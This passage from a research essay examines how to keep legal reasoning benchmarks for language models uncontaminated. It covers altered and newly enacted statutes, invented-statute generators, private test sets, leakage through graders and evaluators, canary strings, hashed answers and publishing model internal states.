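*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar test on newer models. It covers environmental law enforcement in China, and one of its 14 tasks pairs the facts of a real case with two versions of a rule. The first is the original legal basis. GPT-5.5 wrote the second by changing, for example, the range of a fine or the conditions for a penalty. Some of the changes do not affect the case, so a model cannot pass by changing its answer every time.

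In one case, a group dumped at least 300 cubic meters of production wastewater into an abandoned fishpond, and some of it seeped into nearby ditches and a small reservoir. It was a first violation, the harm was minor, and those responsible cleaned up afterwards. Under the original rule, the authority may decide not to punish a first violation of this kind, but the changed rule requires a reduced penalty. A model that recommends education instead of a penalty could therefore be right under the original rule but not under the changed one.

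The benchmark's five best models overall scored between 69.9 and 77.6 out of 100 on this task. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, had the highest score, just ahead of GPT-5.5, which scored 76.9. A model passes only if it answers correctly under both the original and the changed rule, so these scores don't measure adaptation alone. A model that gets the original rule right in 80% of cases, and the changed rule right in 95% of those, scores 76%. A model with the two figures reversed gets the same score, although it is much worse at adapting. Separate results for the two steps would distinguish these cases.

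The procedure may also encourage models to repeat themselves. Yang and colleagues ask about the original rule first, then keep that rule and the model's answer in the conversation when they ask about the changed rule. If the model gives the same conclusion again, it may be following its first answer rather than anything it learned in training. Asking the two questions in separate conversations would remove this influence.

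The word "may" in the original fishpond rule allows the authority to waive the penalty but does not require it to, so a model that recommends a fine has not necessarily misread the rule. If the reference answer is "no penalty", the grader could mark a lawful decision as wrong.

### When the model remembers the law and not the test

A model can fail on a changed provision without having seen the test, as it can with altered versions of the tax Code. If it learned in training that a minor first violation can go unpunished, it may apply that rule to the fishpond case even though the provision in the prompt now requires a penalty.

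A tester can separate memory of the law from memory of the test by changing the facts and the rule one at a time:

| Facts | Rule | What a lower score than in the row above would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Original | (starting point) |
| New | Original | The model had memorized published cases |
| New | Changed | The model relies on remembered law |

The cases in each row have to be equally difficult, or the comparison will not work. The last row also needs a check, because a changed rule may be harder to apply for reasons unrelated to memory. The tester can rewrite the same rule and facts with made-up terms, as in an invented statute, so that the model has no real law to fall back on. If the score recovers, remembered law was probably the problem, but if it stays low, the model probably struggles with the rule's logic.

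### Newly enacted law

A tester can also wait for a legislature to enact a new rule. A model cannot have learned a provision that first became public after its training cut-off, the date at which its training data ends.

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) built questions this way from German law. Their program picks a provision that changed after the cut-off and compares it with the previous version. A language model checks that the amendment changed something substantive, such as a deadline, amount or requirement, and not just the wording. The model then writes a case dated after the change, so that the old and new versions lead to different answers. Experts validated all 312 questions in the dataset, which also covers older law.

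In one question, a landlord gives a tenant notice in February 2025, and the tenant objects by email. Section 574b of the German Civil Code has allowed objections by email since January 1, 2025. Before that, it required a written objection with a handwritten signature. A model that has learned only the old rule will wrongly answer that the objection is invalid.

Prior and colleagues found that models did much worse on these questions without access to the new law. Retrieving the version in force on the date of the case improved their answers substantially, while ordinary web search gave less stable gains. The drop without access shows that models' legal knowledge goes out of date, but it doesn't measure how well they read an unfamiliar statute. A test of reading has to include the new provision in the prompt.

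*Test of Time* (2025) describes a common check for contamination, which compares a model's scores on questions published before and after its cut-off. A lower score on the later questions may mean that the model had memorized the earlier ones. But if the questions are about law and the prompt leaves out the statute, the score will fall anyway, because the model does not know the new rules.

#### How long a new law stays new

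A new law stays unseen only until developers train models on more recent data. The training data of any model with a cut-off well into 2025 may include the new tenancy rule and articles explaining the change. Prior and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the questions about new law, and used newer models, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, for the questions about older law. Keeping the questions private would not help much, because the government has to publish the provision itself.

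A law can also become known before it takes effect. Legislatures publish bills and debates, and law firms write about them, often months in advance. The relevant date is therefore when the text first became public, which may be before the model's cut-off even if the law came into force afterwards. If a bill changes before it passes, the model may have learned a version that never became law.

Suitable provisions are also limited in number. Prior and colleagues wanted some questions to combine several provisions, but too few had changed since November 2024 for a set of such questions about new law. For older law, they had many more amendments to choose from. One such question concerns a blood sample that a police officer ordered in March 2017, five months before an amendment allowed the police to do so without a judge in certain traffic cases. These questions test whether a model applies the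 law in force on the right date, but the model may have seen both versions in training.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) reports that Thailand's parliament has passed 1,031 Acts since 2002, 55% of which amended or repealed earlier Acts. However, in the same researchers' earlier benchmark, based mainly on the Civil and Commercial Code as it stood in 2024, only 2.3% of the citations to that code were out of date two years later. New provisions appear regularly across a whole legal system, but a tester who needs many from a single code may have to wait years.

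Many amendments also leave the rule unchanged. *NitiBench+* takes its questions from court decisions, and 759 of them rely on provisions that have since been amended. For 331 of these, the amendment changed the wording relevant to the case but not the rule. One amendment replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in a rule on dividing property after divorce, and the equal division stayed the same. When 13 open models read the current text instead of the text that the court had applied, their scores on these 331 questions did not fall. On the other 428, where the rule had changed, their scores fell by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. An amendment passed after the cut-off is therefore useful only if someone has checked that it changes the answer.

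#### Which version a test uses

A tester can't tell whether a provision is newer than a model without knowing which version of the statute the test uses. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that the reference answers in 44 of them cite statutes, at least in part, but only nine fully identify the version. Five of those nine are recent studies of how law changes over time. None of the 53 grades a model on whether it used the right version.

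SARA is among the benchmarks that cite statutes and date their cases but do not record which version of the statutes they use. This makes it harder to tell where SARA's statutory text differs from the law a model has memorized, but it does not make the answers wrong, because SARA's files include the text they depend on. The problem is more serious for a benchmark that gives only a section number. An amendment can change the correct answer without changing the number, and a grader that checks only the number will not detect the change.

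The Thai results also suggest that models can be unfamiliar with existing statutes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the 13 open models only the question and the date of the decision, and scored how well they cited the sections the court had relied on. The best model had an F1 of 0.30, and ten of the 13 scored 0.14 or less. Statutes from countries with less legal text online may therefore be useful for testing. However, a model that cannot recall a section number may still have trained on the text, and may also have more trouble reading the language.

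### Choosing between them

The best method depends on what the tester most needs to control.

| | New facts | Changed provision | Newly enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real rules with the vague ones removed; facts from templates | Real rules with an amendment that nobody passed | Real rules, usually with invented facts |
| Cost | High at first, then very low for each case | Moderate: someone has to check each change | Moderate: someone has to find real changes and check each question |
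| Certainty of the answer | High if the encoding is correct | Lower if the change conflicts with the rest of the law | Often low until courts have applied the provision |
| What is unseen, and until when | The facts, until they are published | The change, until it is published | The provision, until models train on later data |

Models are less likely to have seen newly enacted law, but the correct answers to questions about it are also less certain. The answers in *NitiBench+* come word for word from court decisions, so they carry more authority than a test writer's own reading of the law. A new provision has no such decisions, and by the time courts have interpreted it, models have probably trained on it. A tester who wants law that is both new and certain has to choose provisions that leave little room for interpretation, such as a changed deadline or amount.

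A tester can also combine the methods. In the bankruptcy example above, the tester could raise the limit for a vehicle from $4,450 to $5,500 and then generate new cases. The exemption would now protect the whole $5,200 motorcycle and leave only the $3,000 car for the creditors. A model that still used the old limit would answer $3,750, so the tester could recognize the mistake.

The change has to be large enough for the grader to detect. *OpenExempt* accepts amounts within 5% of the correct one. If the tester raised the limit only to $4,600, a model that used the memorized figure of $4,450 to value the exemption for an expensive car would be about 3% too low, and the grader would accept its answer.

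## What leaks when the generator itself is published?

A tester who runs out of suitable real law can generate more invented statutes. But researchers usually publish the generator's code. Blair-Stanek and colleagues, for example, put the code for their 2023 statutes on GitHub. Anyone who trains a language model can run that code as often as they like and train on the output. A statute generated later will contain new words, but the model may have already seen thousands built the same way.

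The smallest of the 2023 statutes show how little the new words change. Each has seven terms, arranged in a tree with two branches at each level. In the version that uses codes such as "s88", a code is one letter followed by a digit written twice, so there are 26 × 10 = 260 codes. The number of ways to give seven terms different codes is

260 × 259 × 258 × 257 × 256 × 255 × 254 ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁶

If a developer trained a model on ten million of these statutes, the chance that a new one matched any of them would be about one in seven billion. Yet all 7.4 × 10¹⁶ possible statutes have the same logical structure. For a person described by one of the four bottom terms, there are only three different questions: whether the general rule applies (yes), whether the subsection that lists the person's term applies (yes), and whether the other subsection applies (no).

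Larger statutes add little variety. The trees are balanced, meaning that every branch has the same depth and every defined term has the same number of branches, so each combination of width and depth gives one shape. The 2023 experiment used five combinations.

A statute that differs from a test item only in its made-up words is a close variant, so training on it counts as contamination. A search for matching wording would miss it, because the two statutes share only short phrases such as "the term" and "means any".

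### What two worked examples changed

The 2023 experiment gives some idea of how much knowing the form of the questions helps a model. Blair-Stanek and colleagues put two solved questions in the prompt before the real one. Both were about a different subsection of the same statute, and one had the answer "yes" and the other "no". The table shows GPT-3's accuracy, in percent, on statutes with nonce terms.

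| Width | Depth | Terms in the statute | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 78 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 13 | 70 | 98 |
| 4 | 2 | 21 | 69 | 97 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 75 | 87 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 75 | 81 |

On the two-level statutes, the examples removed nearly all the errors, so GPT-3 could evidently already read these definitions. The examples show how to quote the subsection, check whether it lists the person's term, and answer accordingly. They also include a "no" answer, which GPT-3 had often failed to give.

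The gain was much smaller on statutes with three levels. The number of terms does not explain this, since GPT-3 scored 97% on two-level statutes with 21 terms and 87% on three-level ones with 15. In a three-level statute, a subsection can cover a term through an intermediate definition without listing it, so the procedure in the examples may give the wrong answer. Finding the right paragraph is also harder. In one reply, GPT-3 copied the style of the examples perfectly but quoted section 1001(b)(2) instead of 1001(c)(2).

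Unlike training, examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights. Two examples can show a model what kind of answer the tester wants, whereas thousands of training examples might also teach it to follow three levels of definitions. The score of 81% is therefore a poor guide to how well GPT-3 would have done after training on the generator's output.

### Training on legal tests

In *BLT*, Blair-Stanek and colleagues did train a model on such output. Of the benchmark's 11 look-up tasks, four use invented statutes from the 2023 generator, five use the US Code, and two use transcripts of witness testimony. The same code produced the training and test questions. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on 9,900 training questions raised its scores on the four tasks with invented statutes from 38–83% to 98–100%.

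The test statutes were new but otherwise much like the training statutes. They came in the same sizes, used the same kind of made-up words, and had questions worded the same way.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues then tested the model on SARA's 276 entailment cases, with the relevant sections in the prompt. Its accuracy rose from 54.3% before the fine-tuning to 60.9% after it, a gain of 18 cases. They take this as a sign that the training helps with more advanced legal tasks. The evidence is weak, because the gain is only about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent. Some of the training questions also used the real US Code, so the invented statutes may not have caused the gain. We can be more confident that the model had not learned to apply statutes in general, because it could find a definition almost every time but was only about 11 points above guessing when it had to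 apply a tax provision to facts.

*BLT* also shows how publishing a generator's output complicates later results. The two best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were released late enough that they could have trained on the benchmark. Blair-Stanek and colleagues suggest that these models may have been better, seen the test questions, or learned from the training questions, which were ten times as numerous. New test questions generated with the same code would rule out memorized answers but not practice on the training questions.

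Training had more mixed results on DeonticBench. Dou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to write Prolog programs for the benchmark's cases, leaving out the hard subset. They first trained the model to reproduce the reference programs, then to favor them over programs it had written before any training. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more likely. The model wrote five programs for each question. A program received a reward of 1 if it gave the right answer, and up to 0.2 if it failed to run but used some of the same relations as the reference program.

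Training raised the model's accuracy on the hard baggage-fee cases from 15.9% to 60.4% when the prompt included worked examples, but accuracy stayed below 1% without them. The model may therefore have learned to complete a familiar pattern more than to apply the baggage rules. On the hard SARA tax cases, the model never scored above 10%, whichever training and prompt Dou and colleagues used.

The hard cases had new facts, but the model had already been trained on their rules, because every SARA case in DeonticBench comes with the same tax sections and every baggage case with the same policy. That training did not inflate the tax scores. However, the experiment may understate what training can do, because Dou and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens during reinforcement learning, while the reference programs for the hard tax cases average 1,236 tokens.

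The model was also old. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same hard cases without further training. Qwen3.5-35B, which is about the same size, answered 34% of the tax cases correctly. GPT-5.2 scored 30% when the statute was in its prompt and 60% when it could search the statute as a file and run calculations.

### Does training carry over to new structures?

Outside law, many developers already train models on generated problems. *REASONING GYM* (2025) is a public library of more than 100 generators, each able to produce unlimited training problems with answers a program can check. *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes the established approach of training models on generated symbolic tasks before broader language training. A developer who added a statute generator to such a collection might only be trying to improve the model's reasoning, without considering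 legal benchmarks.

There is some evidence that this works. *ReSyn* (2026) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning on a few hand-designed types of problem improved results in competition mathematics. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on four generators that use only fictional people and situations. They then tested the models on real-world questions, including those in HotpotQA, where each answer combines facts from two Wikipedia passages.

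For one generator of arithmetic word problems, researchers compared training a model to imitate worked solutions with training it by reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training | Accuracy on new problems from the generator | F1 on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 2.4% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Worked solutions | 77.4% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 0.48 |
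| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 13.5% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Worked solutions | 77.4% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reinforcement learning | 85.3% | 0.67 |

Imitating the solutions taught both models to solve the generator's own problems but helped little, if at all, on HotpotQA. Reinforcement learning improved scores on both. For the smaller model, imitation did better than reinforcement learning on new problems from the generator but worse on real questions. A tester who had only the generator would therefore have ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

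Kabra and colleagues attribute the gains on real questions to a general skill of combining facts, but some of the improvement may simply come from learning the answer format. When they rewarded Qwen3-1.7B only for putting its answer in the required format, its HotpotQA score rose from 0.59 to 0.64, more than half of the gain in the table. The smaller model gained only 0.02 from this reward, so most of its improvement must have come from something else. Reinforcement learning also improved results on new fictional worlds and on problems with more steps than any in training, which supports the idea that the models had learned more than a fixed pattern.

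He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked more closely at changes in structure, using tasks such as inserting and deleting items in lists and trees. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences of operations. Training on sequences improved performance on both kinds of task, but training on single operations did little for sequences. The difference was largest when the model had to combine results from separate branches of a problem. On those problems, the performance of the version trained on single operations quickly fell to almost zero as the problems grew.

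This is partly because errors accumulate. Suppose a model gets a fraction ε of single steps wrong, and its training evenly covered all the situations that arise in a task of T steps. He and colleagues prove that its chance of failing the whole task is then at most T × ε. With a 2% error rate and ten steps, it could fail up to 20% of the time. If combining the steps creates situations that never occurred in training, a low error rate on single steps doesn't limit how often the model fails the whole task.

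In further tests that changed the structures and the operations separately, training on sequences still helped when the trees became more lopsided or the rule for connecting points in a graph changed. It helped only modestly when a task needed a new operation, such as working in several dimensions or turning a description of clinic appointments into a tree. In a separate comparison, a model trained to imitate worked solutions did well on problems of familiar sizes and much worse on larger ones.

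None of these tasks involves law and all the models are small, so the results only suggest what might happen with statutes. A model trained by reinforcement learning on the 2023 generator would probably handle definition trees of other shapes. It might improve little on statutes with exceptions, which the 2023 statutes lack.

### Skill or template?

A model can learn to trace definitions through a statute by practising on a generator's output, much as a law student learns from exercises. If the test is meant to measure that skill, a high score is still valid. The score is misleading if the tester presents it as evidence that the model can apply unfamiliar law, because only the names in these statutes are unfamiliar.

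To find out which it is, the tester has to hold out more than individual statutes. The table shows which parts of a test could be new to a model trained on the "rolang" statutes.

| What is new | Example | What the model could still be relying on |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The same program makes different random choices | Familiar words, wording and structure |
| Vocabulary | The made-up words come from another word generator | The fixed sentence "The term ... means any ..." |
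| Drafting template | "Every portle and every frestes counts as a parkinse" | Trees with branches of equal depth |
| Tree shape | One branch stops after one level and another has four | A method that only traces definitions |
| Legal operation | An exception, an income threshold or a cross-reference | Practice on the same operation from another source |

A new seed does very little on its own to prevent contamination, even if the tester keeps it secret, because a developer can train on the output of any number of other seeds. New vocabulary gives slightly stronger protection and takes little effort to add. New drafting templates take more work, since someone has to check that each one expresses the same rule.

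With the 2023 generator as it stands, a tester can hold out tree shapes only by holding out a whole width or depth. A small change would provide many more shapes. If each defined term could have two or three branches, and branches could stop at different levels, there would be 1,122 possible shapes with up to three levels, ignoring the order of the branches. The tester could publish a program that produces 900 of them and keep the other 222 for testing.

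Legal operations matter most for the claim that a model can handle unfamiliar law, and there are far fewer of them to hold out. The tester can also hold out combinations of operations. For example, the public program could produce exceptions and cross-references but never an exception that depends on a cross-reference. Results from He and colleagues suggest that this would be a demanding test for a model that had practised each operation separately.

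A lower score on a held-out operation could just mean that the operation is harder. The tester therefore needs to know how the model did before the training. Suppose that it produced these scores:

| Test | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statutes from the public program | 70% | 98% | 28 points |
| Statutes with exceptions | 60% | 62% | 2 points |

Here, the model has learned something specific to the public program. If its score on exceptions had risen to 85%, most of the improvement would have carried over, and we could reasonably say that the model had become better at reading statutes. Researchers can make this comparison when they do the training themselves. Outsiders testing a commercial model seldom have a version from before the training or know whether the developer used the generator.

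### A worked example of a split

*Narrow Decision Models*, the October 2026 work on sorting official communications in Portuguese, has one of the more careful splits. It divides its generator's raw material into four parts, for training, validation, selection of settings, and testing. The material includes themes, vocabulary, openings and closings, phrases that indicate facts such as a fine, and whole fictitious organizations. Because the parts share no items or paraphrases, memorizing phrases from training doesn't help a model on the test.

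The model has to read descriptions of an organization's units and send each communication to the right one. The generator replaces 30% of the units' names with meaningless codes to stop the model from relying on the names, which is also the purpose of nonce terms in a statute.

Several checks test for clues that would remain after the split. In one, a simple classifier tries to predict the answer from surface features, such as the length of the text, and the check passes only if the classifier does no better than chance. The developers also plant a few clues to confirm that the check can detect them. A statute generator would benefit from the same check. If it always lengthened a statute by adding an exception, and the exception usually made the answer "no", a model could learn to answer from length alone.

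The trained model found the correct unit for 37.6% of 165 communications to four organizations it had never seen. A method that matched words in the communication with words in the descriptions did so for 15.2%. Some of what the model learned therefore carried over to new organizations, although it was still wrong more often than right. *Narrow Decision Models* gives no comparable score for the organizations used in training, so we can't tell how much accuracy the model lost on unfamiliar ones.

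The split covers vocabulary, wording and the structure of the organizations, but the same fixed rules produce the labels in all four parts. Another check limits how much the wording can differ. A classifier trained on the training part has to recognize the type of legal act in every template from the other parts, and the developers rewrite any template it gets wrong. This removes ambiguous templates, but may also remove clear ones that are unusual. For a statute test, a lawyer's reading would be a better check, because the test may need the kind of provision that a classifier misreads.

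The split also depends on the same people controlling both training and testing. If a tester published a whole statute generator, other developers could train on the test vocabulary, templates, shapes and operations, as they can with SARA's test cases. To prevent this, the tester would have to publish only the training part and withhold the rest, including the code for the held-out operations. Even then, the operations might not be new to a model, because exceptions and thresholds occur throughout real law and another developer could easily write a generator that included them.

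## Can a withheld set of statutes stay unseen?

A private test set is one whose owner does not publish the questions and answers. The owner or an outside evaluator gives the questions to each model and publishes only the scores and, usually, a few sample questions. Crawlers cannot collect questions that are not on the web, but the evaluator still has to show them to the models, and several people have to handle the files.

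### Private legal tests

LegalBench, which includes SARA, was partly private for a short time. When Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) proposed it, they promised to put the tasks in a central repository and raised no concern about leakage. But a copy of the repository's front page from about June 2023 shows that they had posted only sample items, to avoid leaking test data into training. The full release, with data, came on August 23, 2023, according to LegalBench's *News* page, and anyone can now download the tasks. The delay could not have protected SARA's cases, which had been public since 2020.

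Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, divides most of its benchmarks into three parts. A small open set shows what the questions are like. Companies can pay to test their own models on a larger private set. All the published scores come from the test set, which always stays private. The table shows how this works for two of Vals AI's legal tests and for the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) from Harvey, a legal AI company.

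| Test | Subject | Withheld for scoring | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw v2 | Canadian court decisions | 104 | 300 for validation, also private |
| TaxEval v2 | Tax questions | 1,223 | 20 available on request, 300 for sale |
| LAB | Legal work with files | 120 | A large public set |

A newer test, Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, has 193 private questions, all about real law or realistic legal work. Someone with a set of invented statutes could keep them private in the same way.

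### A private twin of a public test

A private set can also show how much models have gained from a public one. GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a private counterpart, GSM1k, with 1,205 new problems, all written by people without help from language models.

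The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard, so the researchers matched them on the number of steps and the size of the answers, then tested the match. People shown four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from the new set. Two language models from before GSM8k's publication also did about equally well on both. For a private twin of SARA, law students could replace the general annotators.

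Some later models scored up to 8% lower on the private set. (Work that cites the study sometimes gives 13%, but the final version gives 8%.) If a model scores about 80% on two sets of this size, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so a drop of 8 points is very unlikely to be chance. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text also tended to have larger gaps, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This supports memorization as part of the explanation, though much of the variation has other causes.

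The strongest models showed little or no gap, but they may still have seen GSM8k. Zhang, Da and colleagues point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve the new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. Training on a test can therefore leave a model's score not much inflated, which may also be true of SARA.

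A score difference between unrelated public and private tests is much weaker evidence. In September 2025, Vals AI reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash on several public benchmarks but scored about 10% lower on Vals AI's private ones, including CaseLaw v2 and TaxEval. The smaller model may have benefited more from leaked public tests, or the private tests may have been harder for it.

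### How the questions get out

An evaluator normally tests a commercial model by sending the questions to its developer's servers. According to *TRUCE* (2024), the evaluator must either trust the developer not to train on the questions or run an open model on its own machines, in which case everyone else must trust the evaluator to report the scores honestly. The second option keeps the questions from developers but excludes most of the strongest models.

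Zhang, Da and colleagues sent GSM1k to commercial developers, believing that these companies typically do not train on such data. As a precaution, they withheld a small number of finished problems from everyone. If a later model did much better on the sent problems than on the withheld ones, that would suggest a leak. However, a small withheld set can detect only large leaks. With 100 withheld problems and a score of 80%, the standard error on those problems alone is 4 percentage points.

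Grading can expose more of a benchmark than testing does. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses LAB's withheld tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether each piece of work meets a list of criteria. The models must be given these criteria to grade the work, so an evaluator who uses ordinary commercial access sends OpenAI and Anthropic a description of the right answers as well as the tasks. Contracts may forbid the companies to train on this material. If questions about invented statutes have exact answers, a simple program can grade the responses on the evaluator's own computer, without sending the answers to either company.

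Evaluators now have a technical alternative to trusting the developer. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions about harmful content. The model processed the questions in encrypted memory, so the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions. The method would work equally well for statutes, but it requires the developer's cooperation and trust in the hardware and software.

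Even if nobody copies a question, scores reveal something about the test. Suppose that a developer tries ten equally good versions of a model on a private set and keeps the one with the highest score. If their errors are independent, the winning score will exceed the true ability by about

1.54 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

where p is the true accuracy, n is the number of questions, and 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. With an accuracy of 70%, the excess is about 7 points on a test of 104 questions and 2 points on one of 1,223. Versions of the same model tend to make the same errors, so the real excess would be smaller. Limiting how often a developer can receive scores reduces it further, as does rounding the scores.

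Developers can also practise on questions similar to the private ones. Vals AI sells the 300 TaxEval questions so that buyers can "evaluate and improve models", and it tells customers that results on its private validation sets correlate with those on its test sets. This correlation makes the questions useful to buyers, but training a model on them also familiarises it with the format, the topics and the kind of answer that scores well.

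Harvey wrote the LAB benchmark and also developed a model, Tenet, that was tested on it. According to its announcement, Harvey made Tenet by training an open model, Kimi K3, on about 1,750 legal tasks with the same structure as those in LAB. Tenet completed almost twice as many of LAB's withheld tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points. It had not seen those tasks before, but its training had already exposed it to their design.

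Harvey also reports gains on other companies' tests, which suggests that Tenet learned more than LAB's format. On APEX Agents, one of these tests, part of Tenet's advantage may come from the software around the model. Harvey ran Tenet in its own software and compared the result with Kimi K3's published score of 58.8%, but Kimi K3 scored 67.5% when Harvey ran it in that same software.

Mercor, which makes APEX Agents, also has an older legal test with 100 withheld tasks. It ran Tenet on these itself and did not show Harvey the tasks or their individual scores. This separation is sensible, but Mercor had also helped build Tenet's training data. If the same experts write training tasks for one client and test tasks for another, they may reuse ideas without copying any text. Contractors, reviewers and outside evaluators could also leak a file. LAB's withheld tasks, for instance, have gone to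 Vals AI and to Artificial Analysis, which launched its own version of the test in July 2026.

Private tests also become less useful as models improve. Vals AI replaced its first CaseLaw test when models were scoring almost 90%. It has since archived CaseLaw v2, describing performance on it as saturated, and TaxEval v2 is also archived. Small tests lose their usefulness sooner, because 104 questions are too few to distinguish between models once most score within a few points of each other.

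### What outsiders cannot check

Keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. Vals AI reports that for version 1.1 of the LAB test, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no model could satisfy and replaced a source document that did not match its task. A model completes a LAB task only if it meets every criterion, so if the 17 criteria were in 17 different tasks, 14% of the 120 tasks were impossible to complete. Nobody outside the companies with access could have found these errors by reading the tasks.

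GPT-5.1 grades the answers in CaseLaw v2 and also ranks second on the test, with 73.4%, while the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 score about 66%. GPT-5.1 may be better at these tasks, it may favor answers written in its own style, or the difference may be luck. Outsiders also cannot tell which, because they don't have the questions and answers. A lawyer who had them could find out by grading a sample by hand.

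Such errors are common even in simple material. A second solver did not reach the same answer on about a third of the 2,108 arithmetic problems first written for GSM1k. Statutes leave much more room for disagreement. Xiao and Cai could find the faults in DeonticBench and in LegalBench's scorer only because both were public.

As Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out, the public must take one organization's word for the quality of a private test unless a trusted third party can inspect it. Delayed publication is a compromise that lets outsiders check the questions, but only after people have used the scores. GSM1k's creators, for example, promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three open models of different origins reached 95% on it.

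### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker that a tester puts in a test's files. Developers can search their training data for the marker and remove any document that contains it. The practice began with BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, and spread to many later benchmarks.

A canary string works only if developers look for it. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can all reproduce BIG-bench's canary string, so their developers evidently did not remove every document that contained it. Google has confirmed that it does not filter by canary string and instead searches for the benchmark questions. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini considers that method stronger because it also catches copies without the string.

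A model can reproduce the canary string without having trained on the test, because people also quote the string when they discuss canary strings. Failure to reproduce it is even weaker evidence that the model did not train on the test. The model may have trained on a copy of the questions that lacked the string, or its developer may have trained it not to repeat such strings.

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues note that testers apply canary strings inconsistently and that anyone can easily remove them. Had SARA carried one, it would often have been lost as the dataset spread, without anyone deliberately removing it. The 2023 article on GPT-3 quotes only the divorce case, and someone quoting one case wouldn't think to include a string from the top of the original file. Paraphrasing cases with a language model, as was done for SARA+, would probably drop the string too. Placing the marker in every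 item helps with direct copies but not with paraphrases.

Markers are more useful for tracing leaks from a private set. The owner can put a different string in each evaluator's copy. If a model later reproduces one of these strings, the owner knows which copy leaked. This doesn't work if someone removed the string first.

### Gates, encryption and licenses

A gated dataset requires users to log in or accept conditions before downloading it. This stops an ordinary crawler, but any approved user can repost the files. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, warn that gated tests can still reach training data through collections that other people assemble, or through text written by models that have already seen the test. An encrypted file with a published password similarly keeps the plain text away from crawlers until someone decrypts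 the file and posts the contents.

Another option is to publish the questions and hide only the answers. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes this for dangerous scientific knowledge. Experts pass each correct answer through a slow hash function, which turns text into a fixed-length code that is impractical to reverse. Anyone who knows an answer can hash it and check for a match.

The method works only if the answer is hard to guess. It would not hide the answer to a SARA entailment question, because anyone could hash both "entailment" and "contradiction" and see which one matched. SARA's largest tax amount is about $2.2 million, so someone could also try every whole-dollar amount up to that figure. If each hash took one second, this would take 26 days on a single processor and under 40 minutes on a thousand. The statute and the facts would also be public, so a developer could work out the answers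 directly.

Licenses can prohibit some uses, but they do not prevent copying. Guha and colleagues list SARA's LegalBench tasks under the permissive MIT license. A few other tasks, including one on Canadian tax court outcomes, have licenses that prohibit commercial use. Whether that condition binds a company that trains on scraped copies is a legal question, and the owner would first have to show that the company used the data. The work on membership tests suggests this is hard to prove from a model's output.

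### Publishing internal states instead of text

In May 2026, Al-Lawati and colleagues proposed a more radical approach, in which each question is published only as the numbers a language model computes while reading it. They call a test "contamination-resistant" if it remains usable for evaluation but is useless for training.

Most language models are Transformers, which process text through a series of layers. At every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, called its key and its value. It stores these and uses them when it processes later tokens. To start answering, the model needs only the stored keys and values, plus the state of the last token just before the final layer. For a model with L layers, the published item would be

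(K and V for every layer from 1 to L, the last token's state at layer L − 1, Y)

where K and V are the keys and values for the question and Y is the correct answer in plain text. Ordinary training works differently. It takes a sequence of tokens and adjusts the model to predict each one from those before it, so a developer cannot simply add these numbers to a collection of text. The answers can be public because a list of answers is of little use without the questions.

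Anyone could run the test as often as they liked, without sending a model or a question to a third party. Al-Lawati and colleagues regard private testing as a bottleneck that puts open-source developers at a disadvantage. They also object to constantly renewed tests because these make it hard to track progress over time.

The most serious obstacle is that people may be able to recover the text from the stored keys and values. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite attacks that do this even when the keys and values are compressed, but say they work much less well on newer designs in which several parts of the model share the same keys and values. A simpler attack may also work. If the stored states let a model answer questions about a statute, someone could load them into the same model and ask it to repeat the statute. A model that can apply the provision accurately from those states can probably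 reproduce much of it. Suggested defenses include adding noise, scrambling the states, and keeping the original model's weights secret.

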